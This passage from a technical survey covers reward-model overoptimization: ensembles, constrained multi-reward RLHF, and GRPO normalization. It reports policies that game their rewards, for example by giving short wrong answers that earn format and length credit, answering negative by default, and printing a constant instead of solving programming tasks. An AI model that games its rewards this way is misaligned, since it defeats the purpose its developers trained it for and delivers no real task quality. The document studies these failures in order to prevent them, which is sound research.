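Afrin and Shihab found no reliable difference between the rules. Five judges chose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean selected a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The best single judge selected a correct solution for 7.5%. The model that wrote the solutions rarely got a problem right, so the test could have detected only large differences.

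The plain mean is therefore the better default for reward models of reasonable size, especially if they come from different pretraining runs. A mild penalty on disagreement is worth testing when the models are small, the labels are noisy and the optimization is strong, as in the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues. Taking the minimum is hard to justify unless a developer has reason to expect extreme errors in individual models. Using more diverse models in the ensemble improved results more consistently than using a more cautious rule to combine their scores.

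### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take five times the memory and computation of one, and pretraining each from scratch takes far more computation. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained one network with three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. The reward model and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model served as the gold reward. Under PPO, the gold reward was similar to that from three separate models and did not decline as it did with a single model. The shared network needed one pass over the training data, compared with three for each separate model.

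The separate models in that comparison were fine-tuned from the same starting point and already share many errors, so the result does not show that three output layers could replace models with different pretraining. An option between the two is LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters to the network for each ensemble member. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers alone.

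Developers can also average the models' parameters instead of their scores, which leaves a single model to run. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) cites evidence from Ramé and colleagues that a merged model may be more robust than averaged scores. In its own test on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgements, merging two models raised accuracy slightly for an ordinary reward model and considerably for one version of its uncertainty-aware model, but lowered it for another version. The test used fixed responses, so it did not measure the effects of optimization. Merging also discards the disagreement between the models, so developers can no longer penalize it.

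A merged model may combine models of different qualities rather than several models of the same one. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports that merging a model of helpfulness with a model of harmlessness gave almost the same trade-offs as a weighted combination of their predictions. Merging saves computation, but the merged model approximates a weighted sum of different qualities, so the averaging does not protect against either model's errors.

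Several recent methods keep the pessimism but change the estimate of uncertainty or the way training uses it:

- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before best-of-n selection.
- *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the response with the highest lower confidence bound. It proves that the loss relative to the best choice shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.
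- *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to an ensemble of policies. Each policy implies a reward, proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become. By the exponential formula, using the lowest of these rewards amounts to giving each response the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, after rescaling.

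A confidence bound covers uncertainty from limited data, but not a preference for lists or length that the reward model would learn from any amount of similar data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that measure how far a response lies from the preference data, because these can grow even where every member of an ensemble gives the same wrong score.

### Ensembles inside a weighted sum

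A developer who wants to reward several qualities can use a separate ensemble for each one, combine the scores within each ensemble, and then add the results. Any penalty for disagreement should apply only between models in the same ensemble. If a helpfulness model and a brevity model give the same response very different scores, it is probably because the response is helpful but long, not because either model is wrong.

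Averaging several models of one quality also helps the qualities that have only one model. Suppose that helpfulness and safety are independent and equally weighted, and that each true quality and each model's error has a variance of one. With one model for each quality, the weighted sum has a variance of 4, and each true quality rises by 0.50 × √2 d. If the developer replaces the helpfulness model with the average of five whose errors are independent, the variance of the sum falls to 3.2, and each true quality rises by 0.56 × √2 d. True safety improves by 12% more at the same KL divergence, even though the safety model is unchanged, because less of the optimization exploits errors about helpfulness.

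Extra models help most in the component whose independent error contributes most to the variance of the sum. That contribution is the square of the component's weight times the variance of its independent error. For a safety model trained on only 3,000 comparisons, collecting more comparisons may help more than adding models, because copies trained on the same comparisons will share the errors that come from gaps in those data.

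## Two rewards optimized together, and caps on each

A developer who sums rewards for different qualities needs to know where each reward peaks when training optimizes them together. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first experiment on overoptimization in composite rewards. They also proposed a remedy that raises each reward to its peak and holds it there.

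### Peaks alone and together

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It had to write the next utterance in conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of transcripts of people talking. Both rewards compared the policy's utterance with the one in the transcript. METEOR, a standard text-overlap metric, counts matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward was 1 if a classifier put both utterances in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

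Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality with a formula instead of human raters or a gold reward model. The formula averaged three other text-overlap metrics with three measures of diversity, such as vocabulary size. They chose it so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how often composite rewards have a peak, because they selected a standard that produced one.

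To find each reward's peak, Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one reward at a time with PPO and no KL penalty, using five random seeds per reward. In both cases quality rose and then fell as the reward increased. They then plotted quality against both scores from these runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the points, leaving out regions with little data. The surface was highest at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. This joint peak differed from the two solo peaks, which they attributed to correlation between the rewards.

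None of the runs behind the surface optimized both rewards, however, and the peaks could differ for a simple reason. Suppose that quality is highest when both scores have risen by one unit, and that it falls with the square of each score's distance from that point. If the rewards have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, a run that raises intent by a units also raises METEOR by a/2. Quality along that run is, up to a constant,

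−(a − 1)² − (a/2 − 1)²,

which peaks at a = 1.2 instead of 1. With a correlation of −0.5, the solo peak is at 0.4. In this example the best level of intent doesn't depend on METEOR at all. The solo peak is in a different place only because optimizing intent also changes METEOR.

The experiment used only one pair of rewards, so it could not show the effect of varying their correlation. It had only one overall measure of quality, so it could not detect whether increasing the intent reward stopped improving the specific quality that reward was meant to measure. It also located the joint peak by score rather than by KL divergence, so it did not test the peak shift that the normal model predicts.

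A later test in the same paper is more informative because it used policies trained on both rewards. Policies held at the joint peak reached higher quality than those held at the two solo peaks. At least for this pair of rewards, tuning each one separately gives the wrong targets for training on both.

### Experiments that vary the rewards

A direct test would train policies on many weightings of several learned rewards and measure each reward against its own gold standard. Searches of research preprints found no such study, though several experiments come close.

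Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, varied the weights on three qualities of business process diagrams: correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to a written description. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in 48 configurations, and equal weights worked best. Giving one quality more weight did not improve that quality and could make the policy collapse into a narrow range of poor outputs. They used the same automatic metrics for the rewards and the evaluation, so the experiment could not detect overoptimization.

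*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes training on hand-written rewards for features such as length, repetition and relevance, and checking at several points in training whether the score from a separate gold reward model rises with them. But the rewards were formulas rather than learned models, and the gold score measured overall quality, not each feature.

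Research on image generators gives some reason to expect that adding a second reward protects against overoptimizing the first. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on a model of human preference alone raised aesthetic scores but made images less faithful to the composition and meaning of the prompt. Adding a reward from an object detector gave steadier, more moderate improvements. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) also reports less reward hacking when two rewards are combined, but notes that their weights were hard to balance. These results may only reflect slower optimization of each reward, since a sum puts less pressure on each component over the same number of steps.

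Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that combining rewards only partially suppresses reward hacking. They report that after 400 steps of optimizing CLIP, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while scores from two models of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

Researchers studying trade-offs between rewards often score the trained policies with the same reward models used to train them, as in *Rewarded soups* (2023). This shows whether one proxy score rises at the expense of another, but cannot detect overoptimization of either.

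### Holding each reward at its peak

The remedy that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed replaces fixed weights with targets. Its main version works as follows:

1. Set a threshold θ_i for each reward at its estimated peak.
2. Look for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy whose average score on each reward equals its threshold.
3. Give each reward a Lagrange multiplier μ_i, a weight that changes during training, and combine everything into one objective: −KL(π ‖ π_0) + Σ μ_i (E[r_i] − θ_i).
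4. Alternate between two updates. PPO improves the policy under the current multipliers, and then each multiplier moves in proportion to θ_i − E[r_i].

A reward below its threshold gains weight, and a reward above it loses weight. If the multipliers settle, the objective is an ordinary weighted sum with a KL coefficient of 1 and weights μ_i, so the exponential formula applies. The exact solution is therefore a policy that some fixed set of weights would also have produced. The method's advantage is that it finds the weights, and the amount of optimization, that bring every reward to its target.

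Those weights can be negative. Suppose helpfulness and safety each have a variance of one, their correlation is 0.5, and their peaks lie at gains of 1 and 0.3, respectively. Under the normal model, optimizing helpfulness to its peak raises safety by 0.5, past its own peak, even if safety has zero weight. Reaching both peaks exactly requires a weight of 1.13 on helpfulness and −0.27 on safety.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested this equality version against an inequality version, which only requires each reward to reach or exceed its threshold. The inequality version's multipliers cannot be negative, so in the example the multiplier on safety would fall to zero and safety would stay at 0.5. This version therefore stops rewarding a component at its peak, but does not hold it there if the other rewards push it higher.

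The researchers kept the multipliers between 0 and 1 in the inequality version and between −1 and 1 in the equality version. The KL term received the remaining weight, out of a total of two. They also tested a version with ceilings and one that used no multipliers but penalized the squared distance from each threshold. The table compares all four after 128,000 training steps, with five seeds each.

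| Version | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Smallest KL divergence with each reward at its threshold | Both rewards close to their thresholds; highest final quality |
| Inequality | Smallest KL divergence with each reward at or above its threshold | Intent rose past its threshold; quality slightly lower |
| Ceiling | Largest weighted sum with each reward at or below its threshold | Both rewards stayed below; lower quality and unstable training |
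| Squared penalty | Smallest weighted squared distance from the thresholds | Lower quality than the equality and inequality versions |

The equality and inequality versions also did better than ordinary PPO with fixed weights and a KL penalty. Both approaches got a similar amount of tuning, since the researchers used ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to locate the peaks. But the same formula set the thresholds and judged the final policies, so the result shows that the method can steer a policy to a known peak, not that people would prefer the policy's responses.

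When Moskovitz and colleagues set both thresholds 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value, because training shifted to reducing the policy's KL divergence once the policy met the easy targets. When they set both 10% too high, the policy kept missing them, so the multipliers stayed large and left little weight for the KL term. Training then optimized both rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality fell below what the correct thresholds had achieved. Overestimating the peak therefore removes the protection the method is meant to provide.

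Multipliers helped more clearly when training went on for too long. The researchers took settings tuned for 128,000 steps and trained for three times as long, with three seeds. Quality was more stable with the equality version than with ordinary PPO. This follows from the design, because fixed weights keep pushing both rewards upward, whereas a multiplier stops when its reward reaches the threshold. So a developer who uses fixed weights has to choose them for a particular length of training.

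### Finding the thresholds in one run

Ten preliminary runs and a final one take about 1.4 million training steps. To reduce this number, Moskovitz and colleagues used the Nelder–Mead algorithm to search for the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps. For two rewards, the algorithm keeps three pairs of thresholds. The equality version trains the policy toward each pair in turn, and the researchers measure the policy's quality at each one. The algorithm then replaces the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the other two, moving further in that direction if quality improves and pulling back if it does not.

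The search had to start from pairs close to the untrained policy's own scores, because random pairs often combined a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, which no policy could achieve. The researchers also limited each pair to an eighth of the run, since the policy could otherwise spend most of its training on an unreachable target.

The single run reached strong final quality with less than a fifth of the computation. Some searches found the highest point of the fitted surface, but at least one settled on a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the three initial pairs may already have included a good one. With more rewards, the search would cover more dimensions, and each measurement would still require training the policy to a new target.

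### Moving weights that balance progress

Other methods also change the weights during training, but this guards against overoptimization only if the method lowers a reward's weight when true quality stops improving.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust weights according to learning progress. Their main method computes the gradient of each objective, the direction in which the policy's parameters should change to improve it. At each step it multiplies an objective's weight by

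exp(η I_i/μ),

where I_i is the inner product of that objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and η and μ are settings that control the speed of the change. (This μ is not a Lagrange multiplier.) The method then rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight relative to the others if it still has much to learn and if learning it also helps them.

Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A rule set each reward to 0 or 1. The weight on conciseness fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. With GRPO, the best checkpoints averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per response, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens for equal fixed weights.

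These results are about the balance between rewards and give little evidence about overoptimization. The researchers had no gold standard apart from the rewards, and a reward for correct answers leaves less room for overoptimization than a learned model of helpfulness. With learned rewards, the method could even worsen overoptimization, because if the policy finds an exploit that rapidly raises one reward, that reward has a large gradient and may gain weight.

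Lu and colleagues' second method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest policy achieves a combination of validation scores that no earlier policy had matched. If those scores come from flawed reward models, successfully exploiting the flaws also increases the factor.

*JudgePanel* (2026) describes weights that depend on the gap between each reward and a target score. Like the multipliers of Moskovitz and colleagues, these weights make training push harder on a reward that is far from its target and ease off as the reward approaches it. But the rule is designed to keep every weight above zero, so a reward can continue past its target. The targets would also have to be set at measured peaks to provide any protection against overoptimization.

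### Keeping the multipliers stable

Lagrange multipliers can make training circle around the solution instead of settling on it. In the simplest example, training changes x to raise the product xy and changes y to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of s, x changes by sy and y by −sx, so the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + s²) at every step. With s = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. Moskovitz and colleagues observed large swings like this in a run of their ceiling version. They noted that the usual guarantees cover only the average of the policies and multipliers over training, whereas a developer normally deploys the last policy.

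*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* dampens the circling with an algorithm that predicts the next update before making it. In practice, each multiplier moves according to twice its current gradient minus the previous one. If every policy update is exact, the last policy and multipliers provably converge to the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. For a neural network, they converge to a region around the solution whose size depends on the errors in each update.

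The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward for helpfulness and a required minimum level of safety. It used deliberately large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The predictive method scored higher on both helpfulness and safety, but the evaluation used the same proxy models as the training.

This algorithm does not guard against overoptimization, because it keeps the safety score from falling too low but maximizes helpfulness without a cap. The proof would also cover caps, since a ceiling on a reward is a floor on its negative. It would not cover the equality version, because it assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is impossible when a score must equal an exact number. The guarantee could apply if each reward instead had to stay within a narrow band around its peak, provided that some policy can keep all the rewards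 inside their bands.

### Why caps need a measure of quality

Even a perfectly stable cap limits only the proxy score. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the constrained approach with a single reward. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. They concluded that the proxy reward alone may not indicate when overoptimization begins.

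A policy can keep its average proxy score constant while some of its responses move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Dai and colleagues found that the proxy agreed with the gold model's preferences in 75.9% of comparisons when responses contained only tokens that the reward model's training data supported in that context. Agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance, when responses had at least one unsupported token. Their method penalizes unsupported tokens instead of capping the score, and they left extending it to several reward models for future work.

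An average can also hide differences between prompts. Ba and colleagues sampled 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of reward scores varied widely across prompts. They proved that a single target for all prompts can lead to reward hacking on some of them. The thresholds of Moskovitz and colleagues have a similar weakness because they apply to averages over prompts. Under the normal model, a multiplier of μ_i on a single reward raises its average score on each prompt by μ_i times the variance of the scores for that prompt. Prompts whose scores vary widely could therefore pass their peaks while others remain below theirs.

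Some methods look for the exploits themselves. *IR³* (2026) describes reconstructing a reward from a trained policy and dividing it into a clean part and a part linked to hacking. A Lagrange multiplier then keeps the average of the hacking part below a ceiling. This targets overoptimization more directly than a cap on the total score, but an exploit assigned to the clean part escapes the penalty. Ba and colleagues use a vision-language model to inspect images for early signs of collapse. When it detects them, the system removes the responsible reward and returns to an earlier version of the policy. This protection depends on the vision-language model detecting slight defects before they become severe.

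Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to true quality, and suggest pausing training occasionally to consult human raters. This could require many ratings. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) finds that frequent audits reduce proxy reward that isn't backed by real quality, and its setup includes gold scores for 10% of training samples. With 512 samples per step and 600 steps, this comes to about 30,700 scores. Collecting that many from human raters would be expensive, while a gold reward model can produce them at little cost.

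## When the easier reward takes over in group-based training

A small weight does not always mean a small influence under GRPO, which many developers now use to train reasoning models. GRPO rescales the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, and this can cancel a weight completely. Several teams have reported runs in which the policy mastered an easy reward, such as brevity, and stopped solving problems, even though the sum also rewarded correct answers.

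### How normalization erases a weight

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of n responses and computes the weighted sum R for each. The advantage of a response is

A = (R − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Unlike group-based training, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward.

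Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns w. In a group of eight, no answer is correct and three are short. The mean is 3w/8 and the standard deviation is w√15/8, so each short answer has an advantage of

(5w/8) / (w√15/8) = √(5/3) = 1.29.

Because the weight w cancels, a brevity weight of 0.1 pushes the policy toward short wrong answers exactly as hard as a weight of 1 does.

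A single correct answer in the group restores the weight's effect. If one of the five long answers is correct and w is 0.1, that answer has an advantage of 2.62 and the short wrong answers have −0.20. If w is 1, the correct answer and the three short wrong ones all have an advantage of 1. A small weight therefore limits the easier reward only on prompts that the policy sometimes gets right. Groups with no correct answer can be common. If every attempt has a 7% chance of being correct, 56% of groups of eight contain none, and the share is higher if some problems are harder than others.

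The cancellation also occurs when every response succeeds. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyses a method that rewards answers for agreeing with the majority of the group and adds an extra reward too small to lift a minority answer above a majority one. When all the answers agree, which they can do even when they are wrong, only the extra reward varies, and its coefficient approximately cancels.

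Adding the rewards before normalizing them causes a separate problem. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that different mixtures of rewards with the same weighted sum receive the same advantage, and *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct response can receive a negative advantage. Suppose that accuracy, format and length have equal weights. In a group of eight responses, one is correct but badly formatted and too long, for a sum of 1, and the other seven are wrong but well formatted and short, for a sum of 2. The correct response then has an advantage of −2.65. The advantage is negative because the response's sum is below the group's mean, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only its size.

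### Rewards with more variance

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that in large groups each component reward's correlation with the advantage equals its correlation with the weighted sum, which is the factor derived earlier. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not change a correlation, so the same bias appears in Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

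A reward that the policy rarely earns has a low variance. If a response has a 5% chance of being correct and a 50% chance of being short, the standard deviations of the two rewards are 0.22 and 0.50. With equal weights and no correlation between the two rewards, their sum has a correlation of 0.40 with correctness and 0.92 with brevity.

MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding:

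A = Σ (r_i − group mean of r_i) / (group standard deviation of r_i).

With m uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√m with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

Ichihara's team tested this by training models with about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was an automatic readability score that varied more. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to write simple English, which scored well for readability. GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO model's output above the original model's in 35.6% of comparisons, against 42.6% for Dr.GRPO and 68.8% for MO-GRPO. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, 70.7% after Dr.GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

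Much of this problem came from the scale of the rewards and a faulty readability score. The exploit also disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and variance once, before training, and kept those values fixed. When they penalized output in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate for Chinese rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

However, equal influence is not always useful. One test combined a learned reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the first score and lowered the second, while MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. The team considered MO-GRPO's result the right outcome for two conflicting rewards that both matter.

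### Normalizing each reward and conditioning the easy one

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, also standardizes each reward separately. It then takes their weighted sum and normalizes it across the whole batch of prompts. Because this last step uses one mean and one standard deviation for all prompts, it does not erase a weight within a single group. In the group with no correct answers, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives the short answers 0.129 before the batch step, instead of 1.29.

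GDPO also keeps some distinctions that GRPO loses. If one of two responses earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one binary reward or two, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning two. But separate normalization does not favour the harder reward. In one of the paper's examples, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two sets of standardized scores cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero, although the paper states that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

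In a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These figures are averages over five runs. The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness temporarily fell. Correctness recovered better with GDPO. After GDPO training, the model scored 29.4% on AIME, a set of competition problems, about the same as its 29.8% before training, while GRPO lowered its score to 23.1%. In programming experiments with rewards for passing tests, length and not crashing, GDPO matched GRPO's pass rates and produced fewer overlong and faulty programs.

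Liu and colleagues then tried giving correctness priority, either by reducing the weight on the length reward or by granting that reward only to correct responses. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy and the share of its responses over the length limit, in percent, across five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, its accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its responses were over the limit.

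| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight 1 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, weight 0.25 | 68.8 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| Conditioned, weight 1 | 68.3 | 10.7 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Conditioned, weight 0.25 | 70.6 | 20.2 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

With GDPO, conditioning the length reward at full weight improved accuracy more than cutting its weight to a quarter. With GRPO, conditioning helped only when the weight was also lower. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, since every accuracy gain of more than a point came with more overlong responses.

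### A rising sum and falling accuracy

The ordinary length reward did little lasting damage to that 7-billion-parameter model, which could already solve most of the problems. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a much larger failure in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics using GRPO, with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had switched to short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards. The length reward was at its maximum for any answer up to 2,800 tokens, so the answers did not need to be short to earn it.

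Such a switch can reinforce itself, because lower accuracy leaves more groups without a correct answer, and in those groups GRPO can compare answers only on format and length. With groups of eight and equally difficult problems, 9% of groups have no correct answer when accuracy is 0.258, and 47% have none when it is 0.090.

The team's remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It tracks the running mean μ_i, standard deviation σ_i and latest change Δ_i of each reward and sets its weight in proportion to the product of

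- softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μ_i)), which is larger when the reward is below the average μ̄ of all the rewards;
- 1 + k_v σ_i/μ_i, which is larger when the reward is variable;
- softplus(−k_p Δ_i), which is larger when the reward is stagnating or falling.

Here softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x), which is smooth and always positive, and k_s, k_v and k_p are settings. The weights average one. Suppose all three rewards are binary and have steady averages of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.9 each for format and length. With the default settings of k_s = 5 and k_v = 1, accuracy gets a weight of 2.65 and the other two get 0.17 each.

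Across three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% with equal fixed weights, but rose to 60.7% with AMRP. Doubling the fixed weight on accuracy gave 45.9%. Equal weights did better than AMRP on the average of the accuracy, format and length scores, which is the quantity that the equal sum measures. They averaged 75.4 against 66.8 because nearly all of their responses met the format and length requirements. The main results come from single runs, and other AMRP settings gave accuracies as low as 54.5%, slightly below the untrained model.

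In a second task, the policy had to answer questions and cite sources. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AMRP raised correctness from 37.4% under fixed weights to 65.7% and citation quality from 81.0% to 85.4%. With the Qwen model, correctness rose less, from 38.4% to 43.7%.

Yuan and colleagues also trained on learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence from a reward model called ArmoRM. These scores were highly correlated. Fixed weights raised all three, and no easy reward took over. The Qwen model's average score rose from 57.9 to 78.9 with fixed weights, and AMRP added only 0.6. But ArmoRM also scored the result, so this test could not detect overoptimization of its scores.

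### A model of the takeover

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain the takeover with a model of one prompt and two binary rewards. The primary reward is hard to earn, like correctness, and the secondary reward is easy, like brevity. The policy chooses among three actions:

- Doing nothing useful earns neither reward.
- A shortcut always earns the secondary reward and earns the primary one with probability η.
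- A genuine attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if it fails.

Theorem 1 covers any rule, such as an equally weighted sum, that treats the two rewards symmetrically, never lowers the total when a reward is added, and gives more for one reward than for none. If η and ρ are both below one, GRPO's average updates make the policy's probability of taking the shortcut approach one, even if the policy starts out mostly making genuine attempts.

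The proof compares the rewards of the two useful actions. With probability η, both earn both rewards. In the remaining cases, the shortcut always earns one reward, while the genuine attempt earns one only with probability ρ. The shortcut's expected total is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of a single reward. Raising one response's reward never lowers its GRPO advantage, so the shortcut also has the higher average advantage at every stage. Since advantages average zero over the policy's choices, the useless action becomes less likely relative to the shortcut and eventually disappears. After that, the shortcut can become more likely only if genuine attempts become less likely.

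Training can appear to be working for a long time. With ρ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and a policy that starts with 45% genuine attempts and 5% shortcuts, genuine attempts first become more common, because common actions receive more updates. The shortcut's share passes 99% after about 10,200 updates. The shortcut earns 1.10 on average under the sum, against 1.01 for a genuine attempt, so the policy has correctly found the sum's optimum.

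A lower secondary weight changes that optimum. Li and colleagues calculated how low the weight must be when no response can earn both rewards (η = 0) and groups have eight responses. The table shows the largest ratio of secondary to primary weight at which training still ends in genuine attempts. A value of 0 means that training ended in the shortcut even at a ratio of 0.001.

| Success rate ρ | No division by standard deviation | GRPO, starting with 85% genuine attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
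|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without the division, the ratio only has to be below the success rate. With it, GRPO allows larger secondary weights on easy prompts but requires smaller ones on hard prompts, where many groups contain no primary success and the division cancels the secondary weight. At success rates of 0.2 or less, none of the weights the team tested was safe from either starting point.

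### Results for eight ways of combining two rewards

Li's team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. In the "brief" setting, the secondary reward went to responses under 200 tokens. In the "negative" setting, it was deliberately flawed and went to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

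| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Lagrangian | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| Distance from Pareto front | 15.1 | 3.2 | 20.3 | 4.0 |
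| Equal sum, Dr.GRPO | 17.4 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 3.9 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Gate | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

In the brief setting, most of the failed policies averaged nine tokens per response, just enough for a guess in the answer template. Some guesses were right. The 4-billion-parameter model did better by guessing than it had before training, when its responses averaged 497 tokens. The limit was 512, so many of those responses were probably cut off.

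The weight sweep agrees with the theory. With the smaller model in the negative setting, every secondary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for the correctness reward alone. Lower weights only delayed the collapse. With the larger model, a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in the negative setting but not in the brief one.

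The theorem does not cover taking the minimum of the rewards, because a shortcut alone then earns nothing. In the negative setting, the minimum offered a reward on only about one problem in twenty, but the larger model still learned to give mostly negative answers. In the brief setting, the larger model collapsed completely.

The Lagrangian version required the secondary reward to average at least 0.5. About twenty steps after the policy exceeded that level, the multiplier fell to zero, and training continued on correctness alone. The policy still did not recover, presumably because it had almost stopped producing the longer reasoning that training could reinforce. This result is not evidence against Moskovitz and colleagues' equality version, which would have pushed the secondary reward back down to its target.

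Three further attempts also mostly failed. A log-sigmoid transformation of each reward gives the same advantages as the plain sum when rewards are binary. Ignoring the secondary reward in a random half of the groups protected only the larger model in the negative setting. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, while a coefficient of 1 stopped the shortcut but also stopped learning, keeping accuracy within a percentage point of the untrained model's.

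On programming tasks, the secondary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. A harsher test lowered the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.3% of problems in four attempts when trained on correctness alone. Training with the equal sum, Dr.GRPO or MO-GRPO reduced this to between 35% and 39% with the 60-millisecond limit, and to between 8% and 12% with the 3-millisecond limit. Policies trained on the sum learned to print a constant without reading the input.

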